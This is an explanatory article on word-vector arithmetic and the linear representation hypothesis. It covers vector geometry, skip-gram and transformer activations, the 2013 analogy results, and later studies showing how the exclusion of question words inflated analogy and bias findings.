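# Word-vector arithmetic and the linear representation hypothesis

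## Words and network states as vectors

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a program learns from text to represent one word. In 2013 researchers found that subtracting one word vector from another could capture a relation between the two words. For example, the vector for king minus the vector for man plus the vector for woman was close to the vector for queen. Over the next decade that finding grew into the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, represent concepts as directions in the vector spaces they compute with. Many researchers who study the inside of language models now assume some version of this claim. They look for the direction that corresponds to a concept, measure how strongly it is present, and add more of it to change what the model writes. Judging whether word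 arithmetic ever justified the larger claim takes a little geometry and a rough picture of how a language model works.

### Vectors and their arithmetic

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. A vector with two numbers can be drawn as a point or an arrow. For example, (3, 4) is the point three steps to the right of the origin and four up, or the arrow from the origin to that point. Vectors add and subtract number by number, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2) and (4, 2) − (3, 4) = (1, −2). The difference, (1, −2), is the arrow from (3, 4) to (4, 2). When the two points stand for words, this difference is called an *offset*. Two pairs of points can have the same offset even if the pairs are far from each other. For example, (1, −2) also leads from (10, 10) to (11, 8).

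The length of a vector is given by the Pythagorean theorem, so the length of (3, 4) is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The usual starting point for comparing two vectors is their dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so that (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. The dot product is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are, and negative when the angle is greater than 90 degrees.

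The dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, which can mislead. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), gives counts of how often certain words appear near one another in Wikipedia. The words *pie*, *data* and *computer* appear 442, 8 and 2 times near *cherry*, 60, 0 and 0 times near *strawberry*, and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 times near *information*. With these counts as vectors, the dot product of *cherry* with *strawberry* is 26,520, and with *information* it is 40,716. By this measure *cherry* is more similar to *information* than to *strawberry*, because *information* appears so often near *data* and *computer* that its vector is very long.

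Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by the two lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Cherry and strawberry now score above 0.99, and cherry and information score 0.018.

### Directions and linear maps

A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, which is usually written as the vector of length 1 that points that way, here (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with (0.6, 0.8) gives every vector in the space a number that measures how far it extends along that direction. The number is 3 for (5, 0) and 11 for (5, 10).

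A point is just one location. A region is a set of locations, for example everything within one step of (3, 4), and a vector is either inside it or outside. Suppose a network marks French text by a direction. Then one dot product is enough to measure how French an input is, and one can add a bit of French to any vector at all. If the network marks French text by a region of some arbitrary shape, neither trick has to work. Take the region within one step of the origin. The point (0, 0) is inside, while (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are outside on opposite sides, and the same happens along every other line through the middle. No reading on a single ruler, with a single cutoff, picks out the inside. (Directions do define some regions: all the points with a reading above 7 on a given ruler fill half the plane. Most regions don't arise that way.)

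A map is a rule that turns one vector into another. It is linear if mapping a sum of vectors gives the sum of the mapped vectors, and scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Each output number is then a weighted sum of the input numbers, and the table of weights is called a matrix. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x − y) is linear. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, −1), and these two results determine the output for every other vector. Since (3, 4) is 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), it goes to 3 × (2, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) = (10, −1).

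Therefore, if two pairs of points have the same offset before a linear map, they also have the same offset after it, though this may differ from the original offset. A non-linear step may not preserve this equality. For example, a common step in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers 1 and 2 differ by one, as do −2 and −1. After this step, the first pair still differs by one, but both numbers in the second pair become 0.

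### How a word gets its vector

Much language software once treated words as entries in a numbered list. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues pointed out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that such a list contains no notion of similarity, so word 4,000 is no more like word 4,001 than like any other. The idea of meaning as a point in space was already old by then, as the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had described words in 1957 by ratings on three scales, roughly pleasantness, intensity and control. On these scales, Jurafsky and Martin represent *heartbreak* as the vector (2.5, 5.7, 3.6).

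Ratings have to be collected from people. Linguists of the same decade, among them Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, proposed an alternative now called the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a word most English readers don't know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice, and has leaves that are served with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts.

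The simplest way to turn this into vectors is to count neighbours, as in the cherry example, but with one number for every word in the vocabulary. Each vector is then a list of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 numbers, nearly all zero. The embeddings that became popular after 2013 are much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and a program produces them by prediction instead of counting.

Skip-gram, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced, is the best-known method of this kind. It gives each word two initially random vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. At each word in a large body of text, the program predicts the words within a few places on either side. Its score for finding *jam* near *apricot* is the dot product of apricot's centre vector and jam's neighbour vector. The softmax function turns the scores for all possible neighbours into probabilities: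 it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the true neighbours more probable. The full softmax is slow because a vocabulary can run to millions of words, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with the faster task of distinguishing each true neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words. After training, the centre vectors usually serve as the word embeddings, and the predictions are not used.

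The individual numbers in such a vector have no clear interpretation. Skip-gram uses its vectors only through dot products, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Training therefore doesn't tie a meaning to any particular number. Any meaning has to lie in the vectors' distances and directions relative to one another.

Which words count as similar also depends on settings such as the window size. In one experiment that Jurafsky and Martin report, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* with a window of two words on either side were words of the same kind, namely other fictional schools such as *Sunnydale*. With a window of five, they were words on the same topic, *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

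### From word vectors to activations

Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) Such a model also starts from one vector per word. It then combines these vectors to compute new ones for the particular text it is given. These new vectors are the network's *activations*.

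The recurrent network was an important design around 2013. It reads a text one word at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as a running memory. At each step it applies one linear map to the current word's input and another to the previous hidden state, adds the results, and applies a non-linear, S-shaped function to each number to get the new hidden state. An output layer turns the new hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A recurrent network therefore contains both a fixed vector for each word, stored in the weights of its input layer, and a hidden state that depends on all the words read so far.

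Almost all large language models today are transformers, which keep a separate running vector for every position in the text. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding in a table and supplies information about the token's position, which simple designs do by adding a second vector. The vectors then pass through about a dozen to a hundred or more layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions by taking dot products between linearly mapped versions of them. It turns the results into weights with a softmax and uses them to bring in a weighted sum of information from those positions. The second part, the feedforward network, works on each position separately and consists of two linear maps with a non-linear step in between.

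Each part adds its output to the running vector, which is called the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this idea central to the study of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layers take information from it and add information to it through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues concluded that, as with skip-gram vectors, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status.

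The *unembedding* comes after the last layer and is a linear map from the residual stream to one score per word. The score for *fish*, for instance, is the dot product of the final vector and a vector specific to *fish*. Because the final vector is a sum, the score is a sum too, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to work out how much each layer contributed to a prediction. Actual models normalise the final vector just before the unembedding, as in the formula in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the contributions add up exactly only if the rescaling is held fixed. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

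This last stage is a lot like skip-gram. Both compute a word's probability by taking the dot product of a vector for the word and a vector for its surroundings, then applying a softmax. Many transformers use the same table of word vectors to look words up and to score them. But skip-gram represents the surroundings with the fixed vector of one other word, while a transformer uses all its layers to compute a vector from the whole preceding text.

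Skip-gram gives the word *bank* one vector for both the river bank and the savings bank. A transformer also starts with the same embedding for *bank* in every sentence. After a few layers, though, the activation at *bank* in a sentence about trees and a pond will differ from the one in a sentence about a loan, because attention has added information from the earlier words. In most language models, later words have no effect on the activations before them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 fixed vectors, and one could in principle inspect them all. There is no such list of activations, because different texts produce different ones. A single thousand-word text in a model with 96 layers produces about 96,000 residual-stream vectors.

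An activation may not mainly represent the word at its position. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers but usually represents the next token near the top, since the model's task is to predict it. The same vector may also hold information about grammar, topic, and who did what to whom in earlier sentences.

There are reasons to expect fixed vectors and activations to be somewhat alike. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. At best, such a model can approximate how often one word follows another, and they compared this with an earlier finding that many word embeddings amount to a compressed table of word statistics. Every full-sized transformer also contains this direct path from embedding to unembedding. In 2013, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues noted that vector arithmetic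 also worked better with more training data on word vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear. They took this to suggest that non-linear models also tend to learn linear structure.

That evidence, however, concerned the fixed vector those networks had learned for each word, not their hidden states. A full transformer applies dozens of non-linear steps between the embedding and the final scores, and theorems about linear maps don't guarantee that a shared offset is preserved through those steps. The regularity among word vectors therefore leaves open whether a deep network's hidden states have a similar structure.

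## The vector offset method and the results of 2013

The king and queen arithmetic comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, a June 2013 conference paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. They examined the word vectors of a recurrent network trained to predict the next word in broadcast news, and found that pairs of words in the same relation had roughly the same offset. For example, *apple* minus *apples* and *family* minus *families* were both close to *car* minus *cars*.

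### The method

If every pair in a relation shares one offset, we can use that offset to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The vector offset method first scales every word vector to length 1, then computes y = b − a + c. There is probably no word exactly at y, so the method returns the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y.

In this example with invented numbers, *man* is (24, 7), *woman* is (4, 3), *king* is (3, 4) and *queen* is (7, 24). Scaling each vector to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.28, 0.96). For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the offset *woman* minus *man* is (−0.16, 0.32), and adding it to *king* gives y = (0.44, 1.12). The cosine of y is 0.996 with *queen*, 0.964 with *king*, 0.851 with *woman* and 0.612 with *man*, so the method returns *queen*. Without the scaling, y would be (−17,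 0), which has a negative cosine with all four words, because the vector for *man* is five times as long as the one for *woman*.

In this example the offset from *king* to *queen* is (−0.32, 0.16), about 37 degrees away from the offset from *man* to *woman*. The method still gives the right answer because *queen* only has to be closer to y than the other words are. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of candidate words, so there is much less room for error.

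Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from the network's input layer. The hidden state at step t is s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t−1)), where f is the S-shaped function, U and W are matrices of weights, and w(t) is a list with a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other word. Multiplying U by w(t) picks out one column of U, which is the word's vector. The network therefore puts every word vector through a non-linear function almost at once, and it was trained only to predict the next word, not to produce equal offsets. But before f is applied, the vector is simply added to Ws(t−1).

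### The first measurements

To test the method, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig generated 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" They took 100 very frequent words from each of four classes (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and verbs) and matched each word at random with five others of its class. The method had to find the right word in a vocabulary of 82,000, so random guesses would be correct only a small fraction of a percent of the time.

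The network was trained on 320 million words. With 640 numbers per word, its vectors answered 34.7% of the questions correctly. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses a table of word counts, scored 11.3% with the same text and vector length. The gap was smaller with 320 numbers per word, the length at which latent semantic analysis did best. There it scored 16.5% and the network 28.5%. The paper's highest score, 39.6%, came from combining several systems into vectors of 1,600 numbers. These vectors scored 62.2% on verbs, 29.2% on nouns and 23.9% on adjectives, which were tested with questions like "good is to better as rough is to what?"

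For relations of meaning, they used a task from SemEval-2012, a set of shared tests for language software. It has 69 test relations, each with three or four model pairs, and a program must rank other pairs by how well they fit the relation. For example, it might have to judge how well *dish* and *bowl* fit the relation between *clothing* and *shirt*. The task supplies all four words, so there is no need to search for the fourth. The score is the cosine between y and the fourth word's vector, averaged over the model pairs. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best earlier system had reached 0.230.

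That was a record, but the correlation was still weak. By October, Turney (2013) had surpassed it in *Distributional Semantics Beyond Words*, which reported state-of-the-art results on the same task with a program that learned from examples how to combine the similarities between individual words.

None of these scores measures the famous example of king, man, woman and queen, and all 8,000 questions are about grammar. The abstract uses the example as an illustration and describes the result as "very close" to queen, and a figure sketches the gender relation with three word pairs. When Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues retold the example, they called queen the "closest" word to the result.

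### Word2vec

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues then set out to improve the arithmetic with new models, which they said were meant to preserve "the linear regularities among words". Most of the computing in earlier networks went into the non-linear hidden layer, so they removed it, which let them train on more text. This produced two models, skip-gram and the continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW. CBOW averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap and predicts the missing word. People usually call the two models together word2vec, after the code that the team released. The team compared designs by their analogy scores, so word2vec's success on analogies is partly a result of selection, unlike the recurrent network's.

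They also wrote a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about word forms. The first group covers capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female terms such as *brother* and *sister*. Many questions came from few facts; a list of 68 cities, for example, yielded about 2,500. Only the exact expected word counted as correct. The search skipped the three words in the question, and this exclusion turned out to be important.

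"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" compared four designs, all trained on the same 320 million words and using 640 numbers to represent each word. Two of them, a feed-forward network and a recurrent network, have a non-linear hidden layer, but the feed-forward network reads a fixed number of previous words.

| Source of the vectors | Meaning (% correct) | Word forms (% correct) | Earlier 8,000 questions (% correct) |
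|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feed-forward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

The type of network behind the king and queen example correctly answered only 9% of the questions about meaning, which include those on male and female terms. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues weren't surprised that it did worse than the feed-forward network, since its word vectors connect directly to a non-linear layer. Skip-gram, which has no such layer, correctly answered about six times as many of these questions. With 1,000 numbers per word and 6 billion words of news as training data, it scored 65.6% on the whole test. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised the best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

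The paper's most quoted equation, Paris − France + Italy = Rome, comes from a table of examples that also includes failures. Given *copper* and *Cu*, the method paired *zinc* with *Zn* and *gold* with *Au*, but it paired *uranium* with *plutonium*. Given *Einstein* and *scientist*, it returned *midfielder* for Messi, *painter* for Picasso and *violinist* for Mozart, but given *Japan* and *sushi*, it returned *tapas* for France. The paper estimates that about 60% of the table would count as correct under the exact-match rule.

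Later in 2013, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues extended the method to phrases by treating frequent combinations, such as *Toronto Maple Leafs*, as single words. On 3,218 questions like "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", their best model scored 72% after training on about 33 billion words and 66% after training on 6 billion.

Simply adding two word vectors often worked too. The nearest entry to *Vietnam* plus *capital* was *Hanoi*, and the nearest to *Czech* plus *currency* was *koruna*. For *Russian* plus *river*, the nearest was *Moscow*, followed by *Volga River*.

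Their explanation rests on skip-gram's softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each dot product. The dot product with a sum of two vectors is the sum of the two dot products, and the exponential turns this sum into a product. Adding two word vectors therefore multiplies the two words' predictions, so a neighbour scores highly only if both words make it likely, like a logical AND. If *Volga River* often appears in the same sentences as *Russian* and *river*, its vector should end up near their sum. This explains addition, but parallel offsets need a further argument about word counts.

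A third paper from the same year, *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013), compared whole vector spaces instead of offsets. In separately trained English and Spanish vectors, the words for the numbers one to five had similar arrangements. The researchers used the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations to fit a single matrix from the English space to the Spanish one, then tested it on the next 1,000 words. The nearest Spanish word was the expected translation 33% of the time, and 53% with several billion words of training text. Choosing the Spanish word with the closest spelling was right 13% of the time on the smaller data. A linear map could therefore match a good part of one language's arrangement to the other's, though far from all of it.

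In October 2013 Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues suggested that non-linear models, and not only simple ones such as skip-gram and CBOW, "have a preference for a linear structure of the word representations". They based this on the gains that recurrent networks made with more text. Their suggestion may be the earliest general statement of the idea that became the linear representation hypothesis.

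The evidence for this remark was thin. The tables in the earlier paper that they cite show recurrent networks trained on only one amount of text, 320 million words. The score rises with the length of the vectors, from 12.7% with 80 numbers to 24.6% with 640. The feed-forward network supports the remark better. With 320 million words and vectors of 640 numbers, it answered 23% of the questions about meaning and 53% of those about word forms. With 6 billion words and vectors of only 100 numbers, it answered 34.2% and 64.5%. More text did seem to make the word vectors of at least one non-linear network more regular.

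### Precursors

These papers repeatedly called the results surprising, though the arithmetic was forty years old. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people represent concepts as points in a space, and that the ideal answer to "a is to b as c is to what?" lies at c + b − a, the point that completes a parallelogram with the other three. They illustrated the rule with eight kinship terms placed at the corners of a cube, where *uncle* plus *daughter* minus *son* gives *aunt*.

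They had made up the cube by hand, so for a real test they used a space that the psychologist Nancy Henley had built from people's ratings of how different 30 mammals are from one another. Its three dimensions are roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems. For "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", *cow* came first, ahead of *sheep*, *rabbit* and *chimpanzee*. Across all the problems, students' first choice was the option nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

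In another experiment they invented three animals, the *bof*, the *dax* and the *zuk*, and taught them to students only through analogies. The students then rated how different each one was from the real mammals, and the average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in Henley's space. Several students described the bof, whose assigned point lay between the elephant and the camel, as something like a camel.

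Rumelhart and Abrahamson didn't think such a space could hold every kind of meaning. They asked where the word *animal* would go among Henley's mammals, and had no answer. According to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Peterson and colleagues found in 2020 that the parallelogram rule tended to capture people's most common answers, but that simple similarity between words better explained the full range of answers.

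*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) describes word2vec as the parallelogram model "reincarnated". The 2013 space came from a program trained only to predict words, whereas Henley had asked people how similar things were. The answer also had to be picked from a whole vocabulary, while the 1973 experiments offered four options at chosen distances from the ideal point.

Researchers also knew by then that a network could discover useful features by itself. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts such as who is whose aunt. After learning from 100 of the facts, the network got all four of the others right in one run and three in another. Each person had a code of six numbers, and although the input only identified the people, one number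 came to represent nationality, another generation and another the branch of the family. Most of the other numbers didn't depend on nationality, so English people differed from their Italian counterparts in nearly the same way. Two such pairs therefore formed approximately a parallelogram, though Hinton didn't subtract any vectors.

The gender offset would probably have failed if Hinton had tried it, because none of the six numbers represented a person's sex. He explained that each relation term, such as *aunt*, determines the sex of the answer, so the network didn't need the sex of the person in the question. A network may leave out a feature that seems obvious to us if its task doesn't require it.

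Computational linguists had meanwhile been solving analogies another way. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) gave each pair of words its own vector, based on the phrases that join them in text, such as "the carpenter cut the wood". This method scored 56% on 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, where college-bound students averaged about 57%. Methods that only compared the individual words reached at most 35%, and chance was 20%. Turney's method requires enough text in which both words of a pair appear together, which the offset method does not, because it derives the relation from the words' individual vectors.

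*Domain and Function* (Turney, 2013), published in a journal in 2012, also avoided the problem. Turney measured two kinds of similarity between single words. *Carpenter* and *wood* share a subject area, while *carpenter* and *mason* share a role, and a good analogy has each kind of similarity between the right pairs of words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig acknowledged that their measure was "qualitatively similar" to Turney's.

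When all word vectors have length 1, ranking each candidate d by its cosine with y gives the same order as ranking it by d · b − d · a + d · c. In the invented example, the score for *queen* is its similarity to *woman* (0.80), minus its similarity to *man* (0.54), plus its similarity to *king* (0.94). A program could therefore find the same answer by computing these three similarities for each candidate, without computing an offset.

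## How much of the score came from the offsets

When Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues scored word2vec on analogies, they excluded the three words in the question from the search. This can turn a miss into a correct answer, though it seems harmless because a person asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" wouldn't answer *king* either.

In an invented example, *king* is (0.2, 1), *queen* is (−0.2, 1), *man* is (0.05, 0.3) and *woman* is (−0.05, 0.3). The offset from *king* to *queen* is (−0.4, 0), four times as long as the offset from *man* to *woman*, (−0.1, 0). King minus man plus woman is (0.1, 1), only a quarter of the way from *king* to *queen*. By cosine similarity to this sum, *queen* comes last of the four words, with 0.956, behind *man* (0.998), *king* (0.995) and *woman* (0.965). The method still answers *queen* because it excludes the other three words. Even if we reverse the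 offset, which makes the sum (0.3, 1), the answer is still *queen* unless a word outside these four lies within 28 degrees of the sum.

These vectors are unscaled. Scaling them to length 1, as the standard method does, would make the two offsets more equal and put *queen* ahead of *king*, though still behind *woman*. The ban matters for real vectors whether or not they are scaled. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) tested vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method that fits word vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. With scaling, accuracy on the 2013 questions was 71.9% under the ban and 19.4% without it. Without scaling, the figures were 65.3% and 25.9%.

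### Answers without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how many correct answers depended on the offset. He trained skip-gram vectors on web pages and Wikipedia and evaluated them on the 2013 test. When the program could return any word in answer to "a is to b as c is to what?", it returned c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%.

Linzen then restored the ban and removed parts of the question. One baseline ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignores only a and returns the word nearest to b + c. With a window of five words on either side, the full method scored 60%, the b + c baseline 31% and the nearest-neighbour baseline 24%. With a window of two words, the full method scored 53%, but the baselines fell to 12% and 11%. The two-word window therefore gave stronger evidence for offsets despite its lower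 score, because the full method beat the baselines by more.

The results varied greatly between relations. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still correct 45% of the time. *Bananas* is very close to *banana*, so almost any small step from *banana* leads to it. But the baselines did poorly on superlatives, so correct answers there depended on the offset.

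Linzen also reversed the questions. If two pairs share an offset, it should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. The method scored 69% going from US cities to states, but only 17% going from states to cities. That drop is easy to explain because a state has many cities and their offsets can't all be equal. Accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though a country normally has one capital. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which uses no offset.

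The full method did beat the baselines on every relation, so the offsets contributed something.

### A broader test

The 2013 test has only 14 relations, and pairs of countries and capitals supply 57% of its questions about meaning. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, for a total of 99,200 questions. Ten relations are inflections, such as plurals and verb forms, and ten are derivations, which make new words with prefixes and suffixes. Another ten are dictionary relations, such as synonyms and opposites, and the last ten are mostly facts about the world, such as capitals and animal sounds.

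Their GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the 2013 test and 28.5% on BATS. (Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a fall from 75% to under 30%, but their first figure comes from GloVe's developers, who trained on different text.) Vectors made by compressing a table of word counts scored 22.1%, with much the same pattern of easy and hard relations. These are some of their results:

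| Relation | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71 |
| Verb and *-ing* form | follow, following | 71 |
| Comparative | strong, stronger | 61 |
| Binary opposite | up, down | 33 |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25 |
| Exact synonym | sofa, couch | 16 |
| Whole and part | car, engine | 3 |
| Verb and *-er* noun | provide, provider | 2 |
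| Noun and *-less* adjective | life, lifeless | 0 |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0 |

The method was right a quarter of the time on the relation in the king and queen example. For a different relation, given *cherry* and *red*, it answered *potatoes* for *potato* instead of *brown*. The ban on input words excludes *potato* but not its plural.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the method's success on BATS depended on how close the answer was to c. GloVe got 59% of the inflections right but only 8% of the derivations. They suggested that *happy* and *happiness* occur in different parts of a sentence, so their vectors are farther apart than those of *man* and *woman*.

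But closeness can't explain every failure. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* with ten example pairs, and only *apply* and *reapply* worked. *Acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, and *adjust* and *readjust* gave *marrying*. With *engage* and *reengage*, *eloped* scored 0.52 and *remarry* 0.51. The distance between *marry* and *remarry* was the same each time, so the different results must come from differences among the ten offsets.

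A low score doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information. In 2016, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka proposed a method that learns from examples what kind of word the answer should be, then picks the word of that kind closest to c. For *king*, it picks the nearest word in a class that includes *sister*, *wife* and *woman*. Rogers and colleagues found that this method did much better than the offset on BATS, and that it did just as well without the ban as with it.

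### Man is to doctor

The ban also shaped some famous evidence of gender bias in word vectors, because it ruled out the one answer that would have shown no bias, the occupation already in the query. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016) took its title from an answer that the vector offset method gave. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the query on the standard word2vec vectors without the ban, and the answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", it changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. With *man* and *woman* in place of *he* and *she*, it changed from *gynecologist* to *doctor*.

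On the 2013 test, lifting the ban reduced these vectors' accuracy from 74% to 21%. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) had proposed multiplying and dividing the three similarities that the offset method adds and subtracts. This variant's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 47%.

Other choices, such as vocabulary size, affected the answers too. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* also used a formula that searches the 50,000 most frequent words for pairs whose offset points the same way as a given one. For *man*, *doctor* and *woman*, this formula gives *midwife*. *Gynecologist*, number 51,839 by frequency, falls just outside that list but becomes the answer when the search covers 100,000 words. With only 10,000 words, the answer is *nurse*, or *doctors* if the formula requires the two words in a pair to be closer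 together.

People also choose which queries to try and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that gave "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round, and the vectors had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had taken a result that pointed the other way as evidence of the bias they were looking for, and they corrected the mistake in later versions.

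Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to measure human biases in word vectors. They accept that the vectors contain these biases, which other methods have found.

### Measuring the offsets themselves

A more direct approach is to measure the angles between the offsets of all the pairs in a relation. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) did this for BATS in *Analogies minus analogy test*, and also worked out why the ban makes such a difference.

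Let o be the offset b − a from the question, and let d be the correct answer, so that p = d − c is the offset the method ought to match. The dot product of the sum with d then splits into three parts:

(c + o) · d = c · d + o · p + o · c

The first part depends on how similar c and d are, and the second depends on how well the offsets match. The third is the same for every candidate. In the invented example at the start of this section, the three parts are 0.96, 0.04 and −0.02, so the similarity of *king* and *queen* accounts for nearly the whole score. Fournier and colleagues found the same imbalance in the standard word2vec vectors, where the offset part was positive for every relation but usually much smaller than the similarity part.

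For vectors of length 1, d beats c only if o · p is greater than 1 − c · d, which is half the squared length of p. So if o and p are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. The offsets in the scaled example given earlier for the 2013 method were 37 degrees apart, which is why *queen* won there without a ban. In the word2vec vectors, the average cosine between offsets was 0.295 (about 73 degrees) for inflections and lower for the other types.

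Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. They therefore disagreed with Schluter and with Rogers and colleagues, who had suggested that the offset is too short to move the sum away from c. The sum moves far from c, but usually in a direction where there are no words, so c remains the nearest word.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.295 are far from parallel, but they are closer to parallel than two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions, which have a cosine near zero. This alignment may not be evidence of a relation, because it could also arise if all countries lay in one part of the space and all capitals in another. Every arrow from a country to a capital would then point roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Such vectors would distinguish countries from capitals without representing which capital belongs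 to which country.

Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the offsets of the true pairs with those of the shuffled ones. Their consistency score is the probability that two true offsets, picked at random, are more similar than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if true offsets are always more similar. The table gives their results for word2vec.

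| Type of relation | Correct with the ban (%) | Correct without it (%) | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6 | 9.9 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

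Inflections clearly have real offsets, and derivations have weaker ones. Standard accuracy had hidden this, since it ranks derivations below facts about the world. For those facts, most of the similarity between offsets survives shuffling, so it comes mainly from the grouping of words into classes. (Accuracy on them doesn't fall without the ban, probably because the right answer is sometimes a question word. If snow is to white as sugar is to what, the answer is *white*.)

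Other vectors gave similar results. GloVe scored 0.860 for inflections and 0.623 for facts. Numberbatch, whose developers supplemented text with information from a knowledge base, scored highest on inflections (0.924), derivations (0.805) and facts (0.674). No set of vectors scored above 0.552 on dictionary relations. The male and female relation is only one of the ten in the facts group, so an average of 0.559 doesn't establish whether the gender offset is consistent.

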